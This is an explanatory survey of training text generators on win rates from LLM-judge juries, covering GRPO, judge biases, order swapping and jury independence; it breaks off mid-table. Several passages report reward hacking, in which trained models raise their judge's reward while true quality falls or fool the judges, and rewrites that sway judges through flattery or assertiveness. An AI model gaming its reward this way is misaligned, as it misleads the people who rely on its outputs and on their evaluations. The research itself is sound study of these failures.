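# Training text generators on win rates awarded by LLM juries

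## How language models came to supply the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model writes something, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. A program can score arithmetic or computer code, but a story, an essay or a research report usually has nothing to be checked against, so developers have turned to other language models for the score. One method uses a jury of several language models, or several copies of one, to compare texts two at a time. Each text's share of wins becomes its reward.

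On a single prompt, say a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, the procedure runs like this:

1. The model in training (the trained model) writes several different stories for the same prompt. Each story is a candidate, and together they form a group, often of eight.
2. The jurors, language models with instructions to evaluate text, read the candidates in pairs, and each juror picks the better of the two. If every candidate meets every other one, a format known as a round-robin, eight candidates make 28 pairs. A jury of three then delivers 84 verdicts.
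3. A program counts the wins. If most jurors preferred a candidate in six of its seven pairings, its win rate is 6/7, or about 0.86, and that number is its reward.
4. The training algorithm changes the trained model's weights a little, so that texts like the winners become more probable and texts like the losers less so. Then the cycle starts again with new prompts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a text generator on win rates, but used a single LLM judge instead of a jury. Each candidate's reward was its average win rate against the rest of its group. *ArenaRL* (2026) also trains on tournament results, in groups of eight. *Judging the Judges* (2026) rewards a small model of 4 billion parameters with the combined output of several judges, but those judges give ratings on a graded scale instead of picking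 winners. Most published training runs pair a tournament with a single judge, and most studies of juries do not train a model.

### Texts without an answer key

A mathematics problem often has a known final answer, and a program either passes or fails its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on such checks, and it has worked very well for reasoning.

The check becomes unreliable as soon as the answer is prose. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) looked at short factual questions, where simple text matching should do well. Text matching marked down Cohere's models partly because they tended to write dates in the Canadian or British style, while the answer key used the American one. Long texts are much harder to check. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write research reports, and they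 point out that such a report may draw on many sources and take many valid forms. Often there is no reference report to compare it with. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference, which is a poor measure of a story's quality because two good stories written from the same prompt may share hardly any phrases.

People can judge stories, but training requires more comparisons than they can easily make. A round-robin among eight candidates for each of a thousand prompts takes 28,000 comparisons, and a training run may use far more than a thousand prompts.

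### From human comparisons to panels of models

The main steps toward a jury of models date from 2017 to 2024. The models in those experiments are far behind current ones, but the design choices have lasted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the cost problem with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed contractors two clips of the system's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict these choices, and from there on it did the scoring in place of people. The reward model gives each clip a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

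$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. The reward was fitted to these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, which is related to the Elo ratings in chess. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

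Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019 (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt and trained a reward model on the resulting pairwise comparisons.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) next replaced some of the human comparisons with a language model's. To train an assistant that would not help with harmful requests, Bai and colleagues had it write two responses to a harmful prompt, then asked a language model, as a multiple-choice question, which response better followed a written principle. About ten such principles replaced what would normally be tens of thousands of human labels. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the comparisons were still used to train a reward model, which then supplied the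 reward. Bai and colleagues also tried something close to a jury of identical jurors. On 438 test comparisons, they had the model reason its way to an answer five times and averaged the results, which slightly improved accuracy. They measured only how well the model could judge, so the result does not show whether averaging improves training.

Others then dropped the separate reward model and asked a capable language model for a verdict. A widely copied prompt comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants. It instructs the judge to compare two answers on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly, and end with A, B or a tie. Anyone who wants different criteria can edit the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new data and training. Lambert notes, however, that prompted judges still tend to do worse than dedicated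 reward models on tests built for reward models.

A single judge is also biased, for example toward text from its own model family, so several groups began using more than one. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, name two early systems, ChatEval and Peer Rank and Discussion, in which several model instances debate or review one another's assessments. Verga and colleagues proposed a simpler and cheaper method that pools independent verdicts from three small models, each from a different company. They compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which was then the usual judge.

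On three sets of factual questions they measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would give:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel's ranking of chat models was also closer to human voters' ranking than GPT-4's was (a correlation of 0.917, against 0.817), and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

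The result is weaker evidence for juries than it looks. GPT-4 did badly on Natural Questions partly because of its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed nearly three quarters of the gap to the panel. Haiku alone came close to the panel on two of the question sets and beat it on the third. Most of the judging was also checking whether a short answer contained the reference answer, which is very different from deciding which of two stories is better. Still, the proposal made the panel of small, unrelated models a standard option. How much a jury gains from extra members depends on how independent their errors are.

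### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. The thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many attempts, it settles into switching patterns that earn points, without ever being shown the right action.

With a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature, and the complete text counts as one action, which gets a single reward at the end. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. To decide whether to make the text more or less probable, the algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would normally get on that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the baseline, typically another copy of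 the language model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The trained model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For a group of G candidates with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of candidate i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

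where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the candidate more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a candidate receives the same advantage, so a story with a fine opening and a botched ending has both reinforced or both discouraged.

Suppose the jury ranks eight stories without any contradictions, so that the best beats all seven others, the second best beats six, and so on. The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.33, which gives:

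| Wins out of 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Advantage | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

Only differences within the group affect the advantages. Adding 10 to every reward also raises the mean by 10, so the advantages stay the same. Doubling every reward also doubles the standard deviation, which again leaves them unchanged. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Win rates carry no information about absolute quality, but they suit GRPO because it would discard that information anyway.

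Because each story is compared only with others in its group, the best of eight bad stories gets the same reward as the best of eight good ones. The reward also cannot show whether training is working, since in a full round-robin with one winner per pair, the group's average win rate is always 0.5. Yang and colleagues therefore used the training reward only to check that the computation was running normally, and measured progress on a separate benchmark. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model's texts with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

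Two devices keep the updates small. The first, clipping, removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once a batch of updates has moved it by more than a set proportion. Liu and colleagues set the limits at 20 percent down and 30 percent up. The second, which is optional, is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made before training. The penalty is meant to stop the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. A coefficient, usually written β, sets its strength. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, while Liu and colleagues set it to zero because they saw no improvement from the penalty.

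*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, far more than the eight usually sampled for tournaments. The number of comparisons probably explains much of the difference, since a round-robin among 64 answers would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

### Evaluating, selecting and training

The same jury can do three different jobs, and evidence that it does one well does not necessarily apply to the others.

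In evaluation, the jury scores models that are already finished. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a typical case, ten models worked through 300 patient records. This called for more than 10,000 assessments, too many for the doctors available, so a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored all the outputs, and the researchers averaged their scores. The jury was consistently stricter than expert panels, which had provided 300 scores for comparison. This error was manageable because the researchers could calibrate the jury against the experts afterwards, and the ten models did not change in response to the scores.

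In selection, judges choose among several outputs for the same prompt. In *JURIST* (2026), a judge compares candidate computer programs in pairs, each win counts as a vote, and the program with the most votes becomes the final output. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) applies selection to creative writing, with tournaments among eight texts from one model. Replacing one trained judge with another, while keeping the same generator, raised the selected texts' win rate against reference responses by 7.6 percentage points. The paper used this experiment in place of training runs with each judge, which would have cost much more. The experiment tests whether a judge picks good winners from an ordinary batch of texts. A wrong pick affects only one output, because selection doesn't change the generator.

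In training, the jurors' verdicts change the generator. If jurors slightly favor stories that end on a moral, such stories win a little more often than they deserve, the update makes them more common, and the next groups contain more of them. The model can therefore adapt to even a small mistake if the jurors make it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps in their main experiments, which is long enough for this to happen.

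Their pairwise experiment shows that an ordinary accuracy test reveals little about how training with a judge will turn out. They trained two judges to imitate a larger reference judge. One reasons in writing before giving its verdict, and the other answers at once. On a fixed test set, the reasoning judge matched the reference judge's choices 94.8 percent of the time and the quick judge 90.0 percent. The model trained on the quick judge's verdicts kept gaining reward while the reference judge rated it worse and worse, a case of reward hacking. The model trained with the reasoning judge did very well with the reference judge, but largely by writing texts that fooled both the reasoning judge and the reference judge.

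## One judge comparing two texts

A win rate combines many pairwise verdicts. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* defines how a judge reaches each one. The judge receives a prompt x and two texts, y_A and y_B, writes some intermediate text, and ends with a verdict c from a fixed set. The smallest set is {A, B}. Larger sets add a tie, an "unclear" option, or grades of preference such as "slightly better" and "much better".

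### What goes into the prompt

The prompt contains the two texts and instructions on what to look for and how to answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked judges which of two responses better followed a set of formatting instructions. Their prompt resembled the one from MT-Bench, but the judge had to check the formatting instructions one by one instead of weighing general criteria. The second text can be a high-quality reference answer instead of a rival candidate, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the judge also writes a critique of the trained model's text.

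A judge forced to choose between two texts picks a winner even when they are about equally good. Judges often still pick one when ties are allowed. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs in which both responses followed every instruction, so a tie was the right answer, but the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases.

The judge's answer can also be more than a letter. Tripathi and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each possible letter, which shows how close the decision was. In *ArenaRL*, the judge writes a score for each of the two texts, and the higher score wins.

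Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), shows how much the rest of the prompt matters. It compares nine ways of prompting a judge or combining its verdicts, and is separate from the training study of the same title. Soumik tested five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. He measured their agreement with human choices on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

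Soumik's rubric, a list of criteria to score before the verdict, covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It made little difference on MT-Bench, where agreement changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, depending on the judge. On LLMBar, Llama scored 8 points lower with the rubric.

None of those criteria was written for fiction, and for subjective tasks the choice of criteria can decide the verdict, however carefully the judge applies them. In one example from *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, a judge assessing a story aimed to reward originality, while the human annotator stressed factually verifiable details when explaining their choice. Judges that learned from such explanations did 2 to 9 points better on subjective categories than judges that learned only from right and wrong verdicts.

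Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0 to 65.2 percent on MT-Bench and from 74 to 87 percent on LLMBar. The other four judges gained at most 4 points. With fiction, reasoning can hurt. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained judges to predict which of two stories readers preferred. Judges that answered at once were right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those that reasoned first. However, the reasoning judges had learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, so the problem may be those explanations rather than reasoning itself.

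### Judging both orders

The standard treatment for position bias is to ask twice, with the texts in opposite order. Suppose that a judge's real preference for story X over story Y has strength d, and that standing first is worth a bonus b. When X comes first, X leads by d + b. When Y comes first, X leads by d − b. The average is

$$\frac{(d+b)+(d-b)}{2} = d$$

so the bonus cancels out, provided it is the same size in both orders.

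If the judge's bonus for the first position is larger than its preference between the stories, it picks whichever story comes first, and the two verdicts conflict. When the judge gives only a letter, the result is usually recorded as a tie. Scores or probabilities can still separate the texts. If X gets 8 and Y gets 6 in one order, and X gets 6 and Y gets 7 in the other, each text wins once, but X has the higher total, 14 to 13. *ArenaRL* adds up scores in this way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) averages each candidate's scores from all the comparisons it appears in, 14 for each of eight candidates.

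Soumik tested the tie rule on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench it raised every judge's agreement with humans by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar it lowered every judge's agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. One answer in every LLMBar pair is better, so a tie always counts as wrong, whereas a single verdict on a doubtful pair would be right about half the time.

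The tie rule harms a reward less than the LLMBar figures suggest. If a tie gives each text half a win, a tied pair contributes the same on average as a single verdict with the texts shown in random order, but with less noise. The reward loses some information about which text was better, but it does not favor the worse text.

A stronger prompt leaves fewer conflicting verdicts to resolve. With order swapping alone, Claude Sonnet 4 ended in a tie on 32.8 percent of pairs. When the prompt also demanded a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, ties fell to 12.5 percent and agreement on MT-Bench rose from 58.8 to 69.5 percent. With the same combination, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0 percent agreement, the best MT-Bench result in the study, but Llama's agreement on LLMBar dropped from 66.5 to 53.5 percent.

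### Style, length and position

Soumik measured each bias separately by building pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. One set pairs plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Another pairs a text with a version about 2.8 times as long that adds elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the marked-up or longer version, minus the share in which it prefers the other one. If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean that the judge preferred the marked-up or longer version in 88 percent of pairs and the other one in 12 percent.

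| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik measured position bias with two identical texts and found that it was at most 0.04 for every judge. Formatting mattered far more, and for every judge except Llama it also mattered more than length.

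Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs to check whether the LLM judges' preference for markdown was justified, since markdown might be easier to read. The people preferred the markdown version 57 percent of the time. Four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53 percent. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between them and the other four judges is wide.

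This result matters more for research reports, which often use headings and bullet points, than for stories, which rarely do. Soumik did not test the stylistic differences between stories, such as a formal or casual register.

Longer texts are often more complete, so the length results need a control too. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length and paired them with the originals. All five judges preferred the original in at least 88 percent of cases. They can therefore recognize a complete answer, but Gemini and Llama also reward padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly penalizes it.

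The low figure for position bias on identical texts is only weak reassurance, because a judge that notices the texts are identical can call a tie. With different texts, the order still changes verdicts. If a single verdict on a doubtful pair is right half the time, GPT-4o's 11-point loss on LLMBar implies that its verdicts in the two orders disagreed on roughly a fifth of the pairs. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because of strong position bias. JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark that Soumik cites, found that eight of nine judges always answered A on pairwise tasks. Judging both orders is therefore still worthwhile, even though it doubles the number of calls.

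### Preference for a judge's own writing

A judge that often votes for its own model's texts may be biased, or its model may write better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these explanations using cases in which the judge's own answer is inferior. It measures bias as how much more often the judge votes for that answer than for a similarly inferior answer from another model of comparable ability.

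*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. It takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it second, the difference is +1. Writing strong answers does not in itself raise a model's difference, because the outside judges rank those answers highly too.

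One explanation is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that judges favor text they find predictable (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. Familiarity does not seem to be the full explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs at similar perplexity, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favors its own. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding tasks, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judge recognized as its own.

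The judges in these studies gave pointwise scores or ranks, or compared texts from different models. In a training tournament, every candidate comes from the same trained model, so a judge's preference for a particular model cannot help one candidate against another, though a preference for predictable prose still can.

Judges may also favor outputs from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this preference using judges that never assess their own outputs. Here too, a simple difference in votes can reflect both bias and real differences in quality. In Soumik's 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers, the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own family.

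### How often judges agree with readers about stories

The largest test of pairwise verdicts on fiction is LitBench, which Fein and colleagues built from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts. Each of its 2,480 test pairs contains two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. Fein and colleagues excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal votes. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that more time online could not explain its lead. Winners were longer than losers in 65 percent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

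Judges read each pair in both orders, and guessing would be right half the time:

| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Small open models | 56–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Best judges trained on 43,827 other LitBench pairs | 78% |

Upvotes also reflect a forum's habits, and perhaps a taste for twists and jokes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected turn or clever wordplay, while many losers felt dry.

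The follow-up experiment is closer to training conditions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best trained judge ranked them. For each prompt, 46 crowd workers then compared the stories ranked first and last, and they chose the top-ranked story 56.4 percent of the time. Readers disagree, so no judge could come near 100 percent, but these pairs were the furthest apart in the judge's ranking, and most pairs in a tournament would be much closer. A judge that does well on stories by different people may have much smaller differences to detect when similar models wrote all the texts.

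Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, set a harder task called StoryRMB, in which the judge must pick the best of four stories and random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Of the existing judges and reward models they tested, GPT-4o did best on the 1,133 items with 66.3 percent, ahead of Grok 3 with 62.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 56.8. Several reward models did worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 story pairs, and it reached 75.0 percent.

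GPT-4o scored 66.3 percent at finding the best of four, which in effect requires getting three comparisons right. If these were independent, 87 percent accuracy in each would give 66 percent overall, so GPT-4o's result is no worse than 73 percent on LitBench.

The labels may also make the judges look more accurate than they are. Four language models first scored the model-written stories. Where their rankings largely agreed, the majority decided the order and people then checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models disagreed strongly. A judge that shares the four models' preferences therefore has an advantage.

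The judges did much worse when a human wrote the preferred story and models wrote the others. Xia and colleagues conclude that existing judges tend to favor machine-written stories. GPT-4o was more accurate when the best story stood out for its fluency (73.3 percent) than for its creativity (63.7 percent).

These judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current judge would score. The difference between fluency and creativity and the weak result on machine-written stories are better reasons to be cautious about using such verdicts as a reward.

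### The case for comparing instead of scoring

A judge could also score each text separately (pointwise scoring), which takes far fewer calls. Eight texts need eight pointwise scores, compared with 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 when the judge reads each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

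Supporters of comparison accept this drawback because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. They argue that judges notice such differences more easily when they see the texts side by side. They add that similar texts scored separately get scores so close together that random variation decides their order.

*UniCreative* (2026), which uses pairwise judging for creative writing, argues that separate scores are hard to interpret partly because an 8 out of 10 has no clear meaning without a fixed standard. Scores also vary with the difficulty of the prompt, but GRPO's baseline corrects for that. *EvoRS* (2026), an overview of reward methods, describes pairwise judging as suited to subtle differences between texts for the same prompt.

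Training on comparisons can also improve a pointwise judge, which scores one item at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) added pairs to the training of such a judge and raised its macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, by 2.5 points to 90.4. The judge still scored items individually and needed no extra calls, so some of the benefit of comparison may be available without a tournament.

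The claim about noise is the most specific part of the argument. *ArenaRL* treats an observed score as the text's true quality plus a random error:

$$\hat{R} = R^{*} + \varepsilon$$

As training improves the model, its candidates become closer in true quality, but the errors in their scores do not shrink to match. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges whatever differences remain. Suppose eight equally good stories all deserve 0.85, and by chance one of them gets 0.86. The standard deviation is about 0.0033, so that story receives an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.53 for an undefeated winner in a full round-robin among eight.

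*ArenaRL* measured this noise on an example from its own training. The judge scored each candidate in a group once, which showed how much scores varied between candidates. It then scored the same candidates repeatedly, which showed how much the score of an unchanged text varied. The two kinds of variation were about equally large, so a difference between two scores was as likely to come from the judge's inconsistency as from the texts.

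The measurement supports the claim about pointwise scores, but it rests on an example query and does not show that pairwise verdicts are steadier. A tournament among equally good texts also produces winners, so ranking limits the size of the errors without removing them. Averaging repeated scores would be another remedy. *ArenaRL*'s preferred tournament for 16 candidates uses 30 comparisons, or 60 calls with each pair judged in both orders. The same 60 calls would allow nearly four scores per candidate, and averaging those would roughly halve the noise if the errors were independent. *ArenaRL* does not report such a baseline.

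Pointwise scores work well when candidates differ in quality. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a 32-billion-parameter judge scored a much smaller model's solutions without seeing reference answers, and the smaller model's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2 to 43.4 percent. Each solution is either right or wrong, so good and bad candidates get clearly different scores. Even on research reports, Yang and colleagues found that one pointwise method matched exhaustive pairwise comparison after the second pass through the training prompts, with the pointwise method at 50.71 and pairwise comparison at 50.57.

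### ArenaRL's test of the argument

*ArenaRL* (January 2026) compared the two kinds of reward in training. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on example solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on travel planning, research reports and general writing. They used GRPO and a variant called GSPO for the pointwise runs. For the ArenaRL runs, they took rewards from a tournament, after trying five formats. All runs used the same judge model and rubrics.

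For travel and research, the results are win rates against reference solutions by strong proprietary models. For writing, they are average scores on three benchmarks.

| Training | Travel planning | Research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 72.17 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 73.60 |
| GSPO with pointwise scores | 17.2 | 25.2 | 73.03 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 80.30 |

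On travel planning, GRPO with pointwise scores did not improve on the fine-tuned starting point, as one would expect if noise dominated the reward. On research reports, the tournament-trained model was also far more likely to produce a valid answer (99 percent of cases, against 17 percent for GRPO). The win rates in the table count only valid answers. In the literature and arts part of one writing benchmark, the tournament-trained model scored 75.02 and the GRPO model 66.84.

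The two judges also saw different material, so these differences do not come from comparison alone. The pointwise judge read only the final answer, while the tournament judge also read the model's reasoning and its use of tools, such as map searches and train timetables, and had a rubric that covered both. A judge that sees a pointless search can discourage it directly, which could explain part of the gain on travel and research even if pairwise verdicts were no better than scores. Writing is the cleaner test because its rewards depend much less on tool use, and the tournament still led there by 6.7 points.

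The 41.8 percent on travel planning comes from groups of 16 candidates. With groups of eight, the same method reached 32.5 percent, and with groups of two, 20.8 percent. Even a single comparison per prompt did slightly better than the pointwise runs, but much of the method's final lead depends on having many candidates.

The evaluation was not fully independent of the training either, because the training judge, Qwen3-Max, was one of the two evaluators for travel and research, alongside Claude 4 Sonnet. A model that had learned to write what Qwen3-Max in particular rates highly would do well with that evaluator. The researchers compared model verdicts with human ones and found 73.9 percent agreement. Given the large gap on travel planning, this agreement makes it unlikely that the whole gain is spurious, but it does not show how much of the gain human readers would confirm.

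### Whether comparison magnifies superficial features

Tripathi and colleagues argue that putting two texts side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, including things that should not count. They recorded which answer a judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style. The model was told not to change the facts or correct any errors. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when giving pairwise verdicts, but in only 9 percent when giving pointwise scores. All three styles worked about equally well, and judges with 70 billion parameters or more were no more resistant overall than judges with 3 billion.

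The MT-Bench experiment has no independent standard of quality, so it measures changes in verdicts rather than errors. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used formatting instructions, which a program can check. They paired responses that followed every instruction with responses that broke one, two or three. Without stylistic changes, both pairwise and pointwise judging usually identified the better response, especially when the other broke several instructions. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, most of all when that response broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed pointwise accuracy.

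This is a serious problem for training because the candidates in a group are often close in quality. If a confident tone decides many close comparisons, the trained model will learn to sound confident.

Pointwise scores are stable partly because they are coarse. On pairs of equal quality, the pointwise judges gave both responses the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time. That was correct in this test, but a scale that seldom separates similar texts gives GRPO little to learn from. When the scores differ slightly, GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by the standard deviation. The second experiment shows that pointwise judges can detect when a response violates a formatting instruction, but that is a much clearer defect than a slightly weaker ending to a story.

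Whether a feature is superficial also depends on the task. An assertive tone is irrelevant to whether a response has three paragraphs, but tone and word choice are part of the quality of fiction, so a judge may be right to react to them there. This defense doesn't cover rewarding flattery or padding, and it is weaker for research reports, where a confident tone can hide a thin argument.

The judges in these experiments also gave their verdicts without first writing out their reasoning. Tripathi and colleagues suggest adding that step in further work, and Soumik's results indicate that it would help somewhat. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the bias remained.

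Contrary to Tripathi and colleagues, *UniCreative* argues that comparison reduces reward hacking such as padding. The training runs by Liu and colleagues don't clearly support either side, because the reward hacking they saw with pairwise judges also occurred with pointwise ones. In those runs, whether the judge reasoned mattered more than whether it compared texts or scored them individually.

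## Jury size and the independence of jurors

A larger jury corrects a judge's mistake only if the other jurors do not make it too. If one of three jurors is biased toward confident prose, the other two will outvote it, but if all three share the bias, voting does not remove it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for larger juries is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between a right and a wrong answer. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

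For an odd number of voters k, each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

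| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The second row shows that voting makes a bad jury worse. A jury can also be good overall but bad on one kind of pair. For example, jurors might usually agree with readers about stories, but prefer an ending with a neat moral to a better, open one. On pairs where the better story is the one with the better ending, each juror would be right less than half the time, and a larger jury would be wrong more often.

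### Effective votes

Companies train language models on overlapping data with similar methods, so the models' errors are unlikely to be independent. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, shows how much this matters. If each juror's error has variance σ² and the errors of two jurors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of k votes has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\rho)}{k}$$

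Independent jurors would bring it down to σ²/k. The number of independent jurors that would give the same variance as the actual jury is therefore

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A jury's effective votes are the number of independent jurors it is equivalent to. Nine jurors count as nine effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated, as five if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.1, and as one if they always err together. Adding jurors cannot raise the number of effective votes above 1/ρ.

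### Nine judges from seven model families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation in a panel of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study tested only judging and did not train a text generator.

Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The two main ones test natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

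Kohli marked each judge's answer on every item as right or wrong and correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

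Kohli also simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, on items of similar difficulty, but voted independently. The last row of the table gives their accuracy:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
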